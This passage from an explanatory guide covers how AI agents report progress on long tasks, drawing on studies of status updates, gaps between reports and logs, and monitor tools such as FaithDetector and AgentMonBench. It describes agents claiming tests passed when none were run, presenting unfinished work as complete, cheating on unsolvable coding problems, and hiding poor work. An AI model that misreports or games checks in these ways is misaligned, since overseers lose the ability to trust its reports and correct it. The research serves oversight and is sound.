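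Participants read requests aloud, such as one to drive to a contact's address and add a fast-charging stop if the battery would fall below 10%. A medium task had three steps and took 26 seconds, while a long one had six steps and took 45 seconds. In one version, the assistant confirmed the request with a click and the message "I am planning", then said nothing until it gave a full answer. In the other, it announced planned steps and intermediate results every five seconds, by voice and on screen, and ended with a shorter summary. Each person tried both versions with both task lengths, once while parked and once in a driving simulation, where they clicked a mouse to keep the car in its lane.

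The researchers scripted every response, so both versions of a task produced the same result and finished at the same moment. Participants nevertheless rated the version with updates better on all four measures:

| Measure | Effect size | Difference with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed | 1.01 | About 1.2 points higher on a 7-point scale |
| User experience | 0.54 | Higher overall, most clearly in ratings of how well the assistant handled risk |
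| Trust | 0.38 | About 0.3 points higher on a 7-point scale |
| Task load | −0.26 | About 4 points lower on a 100-point scale |

An effect size expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect on perceived speed is large, while the effects on trust and task load are small and only just statistically significant.

The researchers had expected updates to increase the load because people would have more messages to follow. The reduction came mainly from lower frustration, and mental demand did not change significantly. One participant explained that a single "complete dump" of the same information was harder to absorb.

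Updates made both the medium and long tasks feel faster, whether participants were parked or driving. The advantage was greatest for the long task while parked, when participants had nothing else to do. The average speed rating fell from 4.10 for the medium task to 3.62 for the long one without updates, but only from 5.19 to 4.97 with them. Kirmayr and colleagues found no sign that driving changed the effect of updates on user experience or task load. They measured trust only once for each version, after participants had used it both parked and driving, so the trust result can't be broken down by setting.

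In interviews afterwards, participants said they wanted plenty of detail from a new assistant and less once it had proved reliable. They wanted the detail back when a task was new, ambiguous or risky. Several said the assistant should check with them first on emails and contacts, but could simply choose the quicker option for a fast-food stop. Participants disagreed about whether they wanted updates while music was playing or passengers were in the car, and many asked for a way to mute the assistant.

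Most of these preferences would carry over to the shop. During its first order move, the agent might send a message for each of the six milestones. After several moves without a miss, it could report successes in one morning message and any miss separately. The checkpoint before deleting old records should stay, because a good history makes a mistake less likely but not less harmful. An agent also has to recognise an ambiguous case before it can give more detail about it, and Kirmayr and colleagues point out that language models' estimates of their own confidence are still poor.

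The experiment did not measure whether people noticed mistakes, but a later section looks at studies that did. The results also don't include how well participants kept the car in its lane, so lower reported frustration doesn't mean safer driving. People trusted the version with updates more, even though both versions did the same work equally well. An unreliable agent that described its steps fluently might gain trust in the same way.

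The study also compared detailed updates only with near silence. A brief "still working" every few seconds might have produced some of the benefit. Kirmayr and colleagues left this version out because earlier research had shown that such cues make waits feel shorter. They argue that people also need evidence that the assistant understood them. That is plausible, but their experiment can't separate the effect of this evidence from the effect of knowing the assistant is still working.

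The results provide little evidence about runs of several hours. The six-hour order move would produce 4,320 updates at one every five seconds. Kirmayr and colleagues limit their recommendations to tasks of up to about a minute and expect that steady updates over many minutes would overwhelm people. They leave open when an agent should stop trying to hold a person's attention and move into the background.

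### Waits of a few minutes

Waits of a few minutes are awkward because people can't easily decide whether to stay. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews about these "micro-waits" with 12 regular users of AI agents at a large technology company. One user said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent in case it made a mistake, but many found its running record hard to follow and felt they were wasting time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven looked at their phones or social media, sometimes for longer than they intended.

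They wanted something useful to do while they waited, but they didn't want pop-ups. The researchers built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits next to the agent's own chat and has access to its running record. Under the chat, Sidecar lists in small text ideas to explore and decisions the agent made without instructions, such as the formula for the number of dishes at a shared meal. The user can open an item, ask about it or ignore it. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, but it can draft a message for the user to send.

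Pu and colleagues tested the Sidecar panel with 16 employees, who each spent about 15 minutes on a task with it and about 15 on a similar task without it. Half of them generated short videos and half built small web tools. The typical wait was about 75 seconds in both conditions. Participants spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. With Sidecar, their median rating for how fragmented their attention felt fell from 6 to 3 on a 7-point scale, and the rating for progress made during the wait rose from 2 to 5.

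Six participants noticed decisions they didn't want while the agent was still working. One said that without the panel, they didn't understand what the agent was doing until they saw the finished interface. Noticing these decisions early improves oversight, since users can stop the run instead of waiting for it to finish and then repairing the result. But the study didn't plant errors and count how many of them participants found, so it can't show how many unwanted decisions went unnoticed.

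The panel also made the work more mentally demanding, doubling the median rating from 2.5 to 5. Participants welcomed some of the extra thinking, but suggestions that were too far ahead or came too quickly wore them out. Several people also paid more attention to the panel than to the code in the main chat. Novelty may have improved the results too, since five participants mentioned it and nobody used Sidecar for more than one session.

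For waits of this length, a short list of decisions next to the work seems better than a series of notifications. Of the 112 suggestions that Sidecar displayed, participants opened 45 and dismissed only 5. They could ignore the rest, but they couldn't as easily ignore a message that covers the screen or buzzes in a pocket. The list only works for someone who stays nearby, and software can't easily tell in advance who should stay. Pu and colleagues tried predicting the length of each wait with a language model, but the forecasts were inaccurate and tended to be too long. They used elapsed time instead, so that longer waits brought more suggestions.

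A product could follow the same principle for notifications by showing decisions on the page from the start and sending a message at the end only if the person has left. Participants who switched away without Sidecar often had to keep checking whether the agent had finished or needed them, and one said "your vigilance is everywhere". A dependable message when the agent finishes or gets stuck would remove much of the reason to check.

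Staying on one page is harder with several agents, and four of the 16 participants said they normally run more than one. Pu and colleagues suggest that a future version of the panel could cover all of a person's runs and prioritize those that most need attention.

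## What agents' own reports leave out or get wrong

A well-timed message is useful only if it is accurate and includes what the reader needs to know. Agents write most milestone reports and final summaries themselves, and researchers can check these against the log.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, did this for 5,851 coding sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers recorded while working on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of them come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

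### Measuring the gap between a report and a run

The study compares each session's plan, log and final message. A language model split the plans into steps and the final messages into claims. The researchers then sorted the steps, claims and tool calls into six types, such as reading files, writing files and executing commands, to compare what the agent wrote with what it did.

An invented case shows how their four measures work. The online shop's checkout page rejects some valid postcodes, and the manager asks an agent to fix it. The agent plans to read the code, correct it and run the tests. In ten tool calls, it reads five files, corrects the postcode rule, reads two more files, switches off the address check for foreign orders, and reads one last file. It never runs the tests. Its final message makes three claims: "I found the fault in the postcode file. I corrected it. All tests pass."

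Omission is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions)

The first two claims each refer to an action, but the third refers to a test run that never happened. Omission is therefore 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

Recoverability measures how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the report alone. The researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action it implied, without guessing at others. They scored the list like this:

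recoverability = 2 × matching actions ÷ (actions in the list + actions in the log)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. A reader of the postcode report would list one read, one edit and one command. Two of these match the log, so the score is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 10) = 0.31.

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order ÷ all planned steps)

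Other actions may come in between. The agent read and corrected the code but ran no tests, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

Repair measures whether the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the actions:

repair = (share of claims that fit the plan, in order) − (share of claims that fit the log, in order)

All three claims fit the plan, but only two fit the log, so the repair score is 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33. A positive score means the report fits what the agent planned better than what it did.

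| Measure | Postcode case | Mean in the study | Sessions measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.80 | 0.906 | 5,115 |
| Recoverability | 0.31 | 0.202 | 5,289 |
| Divergence | 0.33 | 0.357 | 2,646 |
| Repair | 0.33 | 0.105 | 2,327 |

The last two rows cover fewer sessions because agents often stated no plan that the researchers could recover.

### What the sessions show

Mean omission was 0.906, so the average report referred to about one action in eleven. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims.

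Much of that omission score comes from the length of the reports. Each claim can match only one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions can't score below 0.93, even if one of the claims is "updated all 40 product pages". The log also covers the whole session, while the report is only the last message, so if a developer made several requests, the agent may have described the earlier work in earlier messages. The matching lowers the score instead, because a language model matched about half of the claims to actions and tended to credit the agent too readily. The score is a rough guide to how brief reports are.

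Length also affects recoverability. A report that correctly lists four actions from a log of 59 scores only 0.13, close to the study's median of 0.14, so a low score doesn't mean that the report misled anyone.

The study found that agents' reports left out about as much whether or not the work needed correcting. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a reader can't judge how well a run went from how much the report covers.

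Agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average. This doesn't seem to be a fault in itself, since departing from the plan didn't predict whether the developer would later change the code. An agent that finds a simpler fix halfway through should drop the steps it no longer needs.

Reports resembled the plan more as agents departed from it. The repair score, which is positive when a report is closer to the plan than to the log, had a median of exactly zero across all sessions and was above zero in 38.7% of them. It rose with divergence from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. The typical report was closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and closer to the abandoned plan when they departed furthest. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report made little difference.

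Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. Repair can be positive only if the agent departs from its plan, because when every planned step appears in the log in order, any series of claims that fits the plan also fits the log. The study doesn't estimate how much of the correlation this explains. The measure is also coarse, because a claim about editing one file counts as a match for an edit to another. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caution that the result doesn't show that agents intend to mislead or that they make errors about outcomes.

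A manager who approved a plan the night before should be careful with a morning report that matches it neatly, because someone who expects the planned steps has little reason to question an account of them. Asking "Which steps did you drop or replace?" takes almost no effort.

### When leaving something out does harm

High omission is acceptable in a summary. A report with zero omission would mention every action and be as long as the log it is meant to summarize.

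The measure also gives every action the same weight. Suppose the postcode agent had written: "I corrected the postcode rule. I switched off the address check for foreign orders. I did not run the tests." Like the first report, this one refers to two of the ten actions, so its omission is still 0.8. But the manager would now switch the address check back on and ask for a test run, which the first report gave no reason to do.

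An omission is harmful when the missing fact would change what the reader does or believes. Readers normally assume that the agent did what they asked, in the way they agreed, and nothing else. Leaving out the eight file reads is harmless because they fit that assumption. Omissions do harm when they hide something that doesn't fit it, such as the disabled address check, a planned step that the agent dropped, a check that failed, or a consequential choice that the brief left open. Another example, from the interviews behind Atlas, is the unreported sample size of 20 instead of 2,000.

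Actions that are hard to undo also deserve a mention. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched the logs for commands such as recursive deletions and forced overwrites of a project's shared history, and found 1,148. That is 0.3% of all actions and fewer than one for every five sessions, so naming each one would add little length to most reports. Such a search wouldn't catch an agent switching off the address check, though, because that is an ordinary edit. To report the change, the agent has to recognise that the manager didn't expect it.

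### Success claims with nothing behind them

Of the claims in the study, 63% described an action, 32% an outcome and 5% something the agent had not done. A log can show whether the agent edited a file, but it can support a claim about an outcome only if the agent also ran a suitable check.

The researchers compared some claims with the logs by hand. In the examples below, a push is an upload of changes to a project's shared copy, and a pull request (PR) is a request to have them accepted into the project.

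| Claim in the report | What the log contains | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | File reads and text searches of the test files, but no test run | No |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Three edits and a status check, but no push | No |
| "Created PR #117." | Inspections of an automated build, but no new pull request | No |
| "Committed merge resolution." | The merge, the edits, the commit and a push | Yes |

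Some reports also gave precise numbers that nothing in the session confirmed. One claimed 62 new tests and another 39 modified files, but the logs showed only a handful of edits.

An unsupported claim may still be true. The tests in the first row might have passed if the agent had run them. But a reader who sees "all tests pass" assumes the agent ran the tests, and so may not run them.

The study doesn't show how common such claims are. A language model classified 35.3% of all claims as unsupported, but its verdicts failed validation. The researchers coded 99 claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts, and their verdicts matched the model's on only 55. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.185. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the researchers accepted 36%. The 35.3% figure therefore doesn't support any conclusion. The hand-coded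 share can't replace it, because the sample contained only claims that simple matching rules had failed to settle, and the researchers chose it to cover every type of verdict.

### Misreports that users noticed

Users' complaints can also reveal inaccurate reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. More than a quarter of the sessions come from SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap. A language model identified 16,118 such episodes, and two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

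Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.6% of the episodes. Typically, the agent presented partial or unchecked work as complete. One developer asked the agent to check, item by item, that a task was finished and that the feature worked. The agent replied that all 10 items were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

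In more than a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for example by falsely reporting that it had met a condition. A milestone list does not protect against this if the agent alone decides which milestones to tick.

Misreporting made up 26.7% of episodes in command-line tools and 20.4% in code editors. Developers tend to hand over larger tasks in command-line tools, but the gap can't be attributed to that alone because the tools, agents and tasks all differed between the two groups.

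These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often reports are wrong. They also leave out misreports that the developer didn't notice or fixed without comment. This matters most for overnight runs, when nobody is watching the agent work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counted sessions instead, and found severe overselling, in which the agent creates a false impression of success, in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

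Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints per user message fell, but the share that involved misreporting rose. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code and completed tasks, while honest reporting is harder to measure and reward. This would explain the pattern, but the study doesn't test it. The rise was not statistically significant for either code editors or command-line tools alone, so part of it may come from the growing share of command-line sessions.

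A wrong report can also damage the reader's confidence in later ones. For *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) asked nine people to review recordings and messages from web agents that searched for flights, homes and products. One said that the agent often reported success when it had failed, and expected its messages to be little help after a failure. Another couldn't tell what had gone wrong, or whether anything had. The researchers conclude that trust can collapse when an agent misreports its own behaviour, but they base this on two participants' comments and didn't measure trust before and after a misreport. Still, a manager who has caught one false "complete" may start checking every report against the log, and then the reports save no time.

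The ReUseIt system compares screenshots with the expected state of a web page around important steps. If the agent still can't get past a problem after several attempts, the system tells the user where the agent failed and why. Seven of the nine study participants found these messages helpful for understanding the agent's actions and problems, and the other two were neutral.

### What laboratories measure

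Some system cards, the documents AI companies publish about their tests of new models, now include tests of honest reporting. According to Digital Applied (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, that model wrote dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic designed the test and ran it on its own models, so neither figure is an estimate for everyday use. But a drop of that size suggests training can greatly reduce false summaries.

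The SWE-chat recordings of real sessions date from January to April 2026, before Fable 5 came out, so the examples of unsupported claims may be less typical of newer models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the same model with different safeguards), reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was more likely than recent Claude models to make knowingly false statements when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) asked it to and the harm seemed low. A model can therefore become more accurate about its own work without becoming more honest in general.

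Scores also depend heavily on the test. *Section 4a*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a score of 10 out of 10 for honesty in coding work when the model had a system prompt. On coding problems with no legitimate solution, the same model cheated in 20% to 37.5% of cases, depending on its instructions. Cheating on a task differs from lying about it, but a reader who saw only the perfect score would probably not expect the cheating.

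### Compression, mistaken belief and misrepresentation

The same false sentence can have several causes. Take "All tests pass" in the postcode report:

- **Compression:** the agent ran only the postcode tests, which passed, and dropped the word "postcode" to keep the message short.
- **Mistaken belief:** the agent read the test files and wrongly concluded that it had run them.
- **Misrepresentation:** the agent ran the tests, saw two of them fail, and reported that all had passed.

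The manager reads the same claim whether the agent misrepresented its work or made a mistake. A failed test in the log shortly before the claim would point towards misrepresentation, but the agent might have overlooked the failure in a long run, and the log wouldn't show that. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause in 48% of the misreporting episodes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think that when the agent made the unsupported claims in their study, it may well have believed it had reached the state it described.

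Better instructions are most likely to fix compression, because the agent has the information and only needs to be told to include it. The manager could write, "List any change outside the task, any planned step you dropped, and any check that failed or that you didn't run." This adds a few lines and targets the omissions that do harm. Asking for "more detail" might only add the eight file reads.

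Instructions can also prevent some mistaken beliefs by making the agent check before it reports. The instruction "Don't report that tests pass unless you have run them since your last edit" would have caught the error in the postcode case, but it wouldn't help if the agent ran the wrong tests or misread the result. The developer who received the "10 of 10" reply had explicitly asked for a full check, and the claim was still wrong. Catching errors like that requires a check that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, such as a test that ordinary software runs and records.

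Misrepresentation is the hardest to fix by instruction. The closest evidence comes from the coding problems with no legitimate solution. *Claude Code*, another page of the online summary, gives the share of cases in which each model cheated, with and without an instruction against it:

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
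| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |

The instruction helped every model, but none stopped cheating. The test measures how the models worked, not what they reported, so it is only indirect evidence about false reports. Agents can also mislead by omitting information. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without saying so. An agent that conceals poor work may also ignore an instruction to disclose it, so the solution requires training, along with evidence that the agent doesn't write itself.

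Some instructions can make reports worse. An agent told to finish everything may have more reason to call unfinished work complete. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says the model sometimes stops a long task early and ends with a list of what remains or an offer to continue. The guide suggests adding an instruction to keep going, which makes sense, but readers need the list of remaining work when the agent does stop. A safer brief would ask for both: "Finish the whole task. If you can't, say what is left and why."

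## Writing a report that can be checked

Even when a brief asks for an honest report, the reader needs a way to check it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from SWE-chat with the records of the work behind them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Much of the work behind such claims had really been done. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong place, so the pull request the developer was waiting for hadn't changed. If the report had named the destination, the developer could have checked it and found the mistake.

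### The seven parts

A milestone report that someone can check and act on has seven parts, in this order:

| Part | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Result against the agreed milestone | An activity, or an easier test, passing for the result |
| The check behind the result | A claim with no test behind it, or one that goes further than the test |
| Choices the user didn't specify | The user unknowingly accepting a decision they would have made differently |
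| Departures from the plan | The user assuming that the approved plan describes the work |
| What the agent didn't do or didn't find | The user taking silence for success |
| Actions that nobody can undo | The user relying on an option that no longer exists |
| The decision now needed | The agent or the project waiting while the user thinks all is well |

The result should repeat the agreed wording, because a small change can describe a different test without the reader noticing. "All the order numbers are in the new database" sounds like the shop's third milestone, but it would be true even if some orders appeared twice.

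Yang and colleagues recommend that when an agent reports a check, it state which version it tested, under what conditions, which record supports the claim, and what remains untested. One agent in their study tested a plugin with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung the next time the user tried it. A better report would have given the 19-millisecond result, said that it came from a mock client, and added that the plugin had not yet been tested in the real program.

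Sun and colleagues use three sentences to describe a choice the user left unspecified: what the agent decided, what follows from it, and what the user should confirm. This format also works well in a report. For the shop, the agent could write, "I left the delivery address empty in 1,900 orders. The shop can't ship these orders until someone fills it in. Please confirm that you prefer this to copying the whole note into the address field."

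When an agent departs from the plan, its report also needs to explain how the change affects the results. In one of Sun and colleagues' test cases, an agent was comparing a new search method with an old one when the software for running problems in parallel failed. The agent ran the problems one at a time instead and disclosed the switch. It didn't notice that this also changed the random numbers each problem received, so the comparison was no longer like for like. A corrected rerun still favoured the new method, but nobody could have known that from the original report.

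"No errors found" can mean that the agent looked and found none, or that it never looked, so the agent should say which. The decision comes last because it depends on everything before it, but if the reader will see only the first line, as in a phone notification, that line needs both the result and the decision.

Each part also needs enough detail to be useful. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, such as which test scripts an agent had created and what each one did. The model scored 92.7% with the full record of the run and 52.0% with only the agent's reports. Two human annotators estimated that the reports mentioned more than half of the missing information, but in too little detail to answer the questions.

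Merely mentioning the missing fact made no measurable difference, but adding evidence about it raised the score by 19 points compared with the mention alone. The researchers could see the correct answers when they chose that evidence, so evidence chosen by an agent would probably help less. People may also read reports differently from a model.

The same study gives mixed evidence on templates. When a model rewrote the reports from the full record at about the same total length, scores rose from 67% to 75%, whether or not its instructions targeted the usual gaps. A separate test kept the original reports and added a summary. Readers given a free-form summary recovered 3% of the facts they couldn't infer from elsewhere, compared with 28% for a structured summary and 60% for one aimed at the usual gaps. However, the targeted summary was more than three times as long as the free-form one, and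 at roughly equal length it reached only 11%. A template therefore seems worthwhile, but much of its benefit comes from making reports longer, and longer reports take more time to read.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

A claim about an action should link to the tool call that carried it out. For example, "I left the address field empty in 1,900 orders" should link to the command that wrote those records. A claim about an outcome should link to the action that checked it. "All 120,000 order numbers appear exactly once" should link to the query that counted them, not to the copying command, which could have finished without an error and still dropped some orders.

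Agents sometimes offer an action as proof of its outcome. Yang and colleagues classified 339 faulty claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted. In 56 of them, the agent had treated a real edit or a limited check as proof that something worked.

The agent must also check the right version. Another agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The agent had run a health check, but on the previous version. The link should show what the agent checked and when.

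Some products have had such links for a while. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) includes the standing instructions for an early version of its coding agent, which had to cite lines in files for code changes and lines of terminal output for test results. *TRACER* (2026) also labels the links. Each sentence of an answer points to a passage in a tool result, and a label shows whether the sentence quotes the passage, compresses it or is an inference from it. A reader with little time could start with the inferences, because that is where the agent has added the most.

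Evidence linked in a report may still not support the claim. One agent ran a tool that looks for mistakes in code, filtered the output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." The tool did print that line, but it can do so even when it has found errors. If the agent had shown the line beside its claim, the user would at least have had a chance to notice the problem.

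Some claims are found to be wrong after the report is sent. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes storing the claim, its evidence and the result of any verification as separate records. If the manager discovers at noon that the monthly totals left out refunds, the system can withdraw the claim about the totals without changing the morning's report.

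*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, describes reliably linking every claim in a long run to its evidence as an unsolved problem. Agents may paraphrase, summarize and combine evidence several times before it reaches a report. For now, it makes sense to insist on links for the claims that a decision depends on.

### Who should write the report

The working agent knows the most about the run. When Xu and colleagues questioned agents directly, the agents answered 93.6% of the questions about their own work, so they had most of the information their reports left out. The agent can also explain why it made a choice. But it will repeat any mistaken belief it holds, and it may judge its own work too favorably. If the shop's agent thinks the 1,000 most recent orders made a good trial, it has no reason to mention how it picked them.

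A second model that reads the log doesn't have to share those beliefs. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in a set of reports, using the logs. It caught 60% of the claims that human annotators had marked, and 79% of its flags were correct. FaithDetector, the researchers' own system, uses the same model with guidance based on common reporting errors. It caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. The two setups also differed in other ways, so the guidance may not account for the whole improvement.

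FaithDetector still missed about one faulty claim in eight. It also raised some needless alarms, such as objecting that an agent hadn't confirmed that a file existed when the agent's installation command normally creates it. A second model also can't take into account anything missing from the log, such as a change the manager approved by phone.

Fixed code, meaning ordinary software that counts and extracts events, can't be persuaded to give a favourable account. Augment Code's *Agent Turn Summary* (2025) describes a feature that ends each response with a line like "32 tool calls, 3 files modified", which the user can expand. The user can quickly see whether the agent made more tool calls or modified more files than expected. But the count doesn't distinguish a file with a corrected spelling mistake from one with a disabled address check.

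Code can check more when it has something to compare against. In *NumTrace* (2026), a program finds the numerical claims in a financial report, traces each to an exact place in a source document, and scores it against a known correct answer. Code could check order counts and monthly totals against the shop's old database in the same way. It couldn't use the database to check whether a free-text note contains a usable address, and it would run only the comparisons somebody had thought to write.

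For the order move, code could supply the counts, times and deletions, while the agent explains its choices and the decision it needs from the manager. A second model could then compare the draft with the log. If its findings differ from the agent's account on something that affects the decision, the manager should see both.

### Helping a second model find the important decisions

A second model, or monitor, has to pick out a few important decisions from a long record. Sun and colleagues developed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG), which reorganises the record before the monitor reads it. On the order move, it would work like this:

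1. Ordinary code splits the log into pieces of evidence and gives each an identifier. A paragraph written by the agent is one piece, and a tool call together with its result is another.
2. The code groups the pieces into behaviours. Each behaviour combines what the user asked for, what the agent did about it, and what the agent told the user. One behaviour would contain the request for complete orders, the three failed attempts to extract addresses, and the agent's message about them.
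3. It groups behaviours that belong to the same task, such as copying the orders or checking their fields.
4. It links the tasks, recording which came after which and where one refers back to another.
5. It presents the tasks to the monitor with the original evidence and its place in the log, and marks which task is current.
6. The monitor, a language model, compares this view with the user's requirements. It names decisions the user should verify and cites the evidence by its identifiers.

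The method also works on program code, where a behaviour consists of a condition, an operation and a result. The links show which functions call one another or pass data between them. The software ranks files by how well they match the task document. Once the monitor has chosen files, it receives the relevant functions and those directly linked to them.

To test monitors, the researchers built AgentMonBench, a benchmark with three sets of 100 examples:

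- **Unspecified behaviour (SpecGAP).** The researchers deleted requirements from a task document and left the matching code in place. The monitor has to find what the code does that the document no longer covers. A missing rule about unanswered questions, for example, could reverse a ranking of AI models.
- **Silently changed behaviour (SilentSwap).** The document stays the same, but the code contains five changes that the existing tests don't catch. One change might replace an exact comparison of answers with a looser comparison of their meaning.
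- **Decisions that users later objected to (FeedbackTrace).** Each example is a real session from SWE-chat that stops just before the user objects. The monitor has to name the decision behind the objection, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

The table shows scores for three of the eight models, first without the graph and then with it. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
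|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: finding missing requirements | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.376 → 0.372 |
| SilentSwap: locating the changed code | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.262 → 0.492 |
| SilentSwap: explaining the changes | 0.690 → 0.730 | 0.583 → 0.603 | 0.125 → 0.155 |
| FeedbackTrace: naming the decision | 0.420 → 0.505 | 0.513 → 0.508 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
| FeedbackTrace: citing the evidence | 0.550 → 0.610 | 0.540 → 0.580 | 0.540 → 0.600 |

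The numbers measure different things. The score for missing requirements combines how many the monitor found with how many of its findings were right. The location score measures how much the lines it cited overlap with the changed lines. For explaining the changes, the monitor earns 1 point per example if it explains all five correctly, half a point for four, and nothing for three or fewer, so Kimi K3's 0.730 doesn't mean it explained 73% of the changes. For naming the decision, the monitor earns 1 point for a full match and half a point for a partial one. The last row is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence.

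The graph helped most with finding the relevant code and less with understanding. Some scores didn't improve. Terra was no better at naming the decisions users objected to, and DeepSeek was no better at finding missing requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the eight, scored 0.598 for explaining changes both with and without the graph. Two other language models judged the answers about requirements, explanations and decisions. They disagreed about whether DeepSeek had become slightly worse at finding missing requirements, so small differences in those rows mean little.

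Across three models, monitors working without the graph gave correct evidence for 67% of the shortest third of FeedbackTrace sessions and 42% of the longest third. With the graph, the figure for the longest third was about 11 points higher.

Every example in the main benchmark contains something to find, which isn't true of real use. A separate test used 50 sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without. Even with the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna gave a false alarm in 84% of the sessions without one, so its alerts would be nearly useless to a busy manager. With the graph, GLM-5.3's false alarm rate fell from 36% to 16%, and the share of real cases it caught rose from 46% to 54%.

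The researchers also examined the FeedbackTrace failures of Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In every case, the monitor had the relevant events but didn't fully identify the decision. Better organisation can't fix that, because the monitor also has to recognise why an event matters to the user.

Sun and colleagues also connected the graph to Codex and ran five research tasks, once with the graph and once without. In one task, Codex without the graph reported that a connection to an outside service had passed its checks. With the graph, Codex found that the checks had reused a stored answer and never contacted the service, and it told the user that the connection was still untested. In another task, Codex without the graph chose a model that scored 90 out of 120 over the original, which scored 86. With the graph, Codex discovered that some of the new model's extra training data came from the test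 used to compare the two, and it kept the original. The researchers built all five tasks around known problems, so the results illustrate what a review with the graph can catch, but not how often it would.

### Evidence the reader can use

Evidence is easier to check when the reader can explore it. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) studied agents that search the web for answers, such as the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. Across 96 runs, agents took an average of about 12 steps and visited 5 pages, but only a quarter of the steps were needed to verify the answer. An ordinary link may not help much, because the page often opens without the agent's search terms and filters.

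HANSEL first converts the log into a standard sequence of steps. A language model picks out the pages and passages the answer is based on. HANSEL then reopens those pages in its own window, repeats the agent's searches, filters and scrolling, and highlights the relevant passages in red. In the apartment example, a user could see that the agent had searched in Highland Park instead of Detroit, correct the location on the page and get new results with the other filters still in place.

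About 80% of the pages HANSEL selected were relevant, and it found 86% of the relevant pages, so a user who looks only at its selection may miss something important. An empty selection can also be informative, for example when an agent answers from memory without visiting a page that supports the answer.

Fourteen people tested HANSEL against an interface that showed the agent's answer with links to its sources. Both interfaces included a step-by-step record of the run. Each person checked eight answers, four with each, and corrected any they thought were wrong. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

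| Measure | Without HANSEL | With HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on tasks answered correctly | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct final answers | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

People worked faster with HANSEL and reported less effort. Overall, they gave 46 correct answers out of 56 with it and 42 out of 56 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy. When the agent was wrong, people using HANSEL still submitted a wrong answer in 9 of 28 tasks. Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants checked whether the agent had taken the expected steps but not whether those steps were right.

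A researcher was present throughout and had asked for correct answers, so people may check less carefully in everyday use. The tasks also had clear answers, unlike many choices an agent makes in a long run. The idea still suits the shop, because instead of listing 1,900 order numbers, the report could open the new database with a filter for missing addresses, so the manager could look through the orders and their notes.

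### Two reports on the order database

At 7 a.m., the manager could wake up to this report:

> The migration is complete. All 120,000 orders are in the new database, with none missing or duplicated. The monthly totals match the old database. I handled some formatting differences in older orders. The shop's software works with the new database, so you can reopen at 8 a.m.

Or the agent could have written this one:

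> **Result:** I reached five of the six milestones. I missed milestone 4, "Every order has all its required fields", because 1,900 older orders have no delivery address. The other 118,100 are complete.
>
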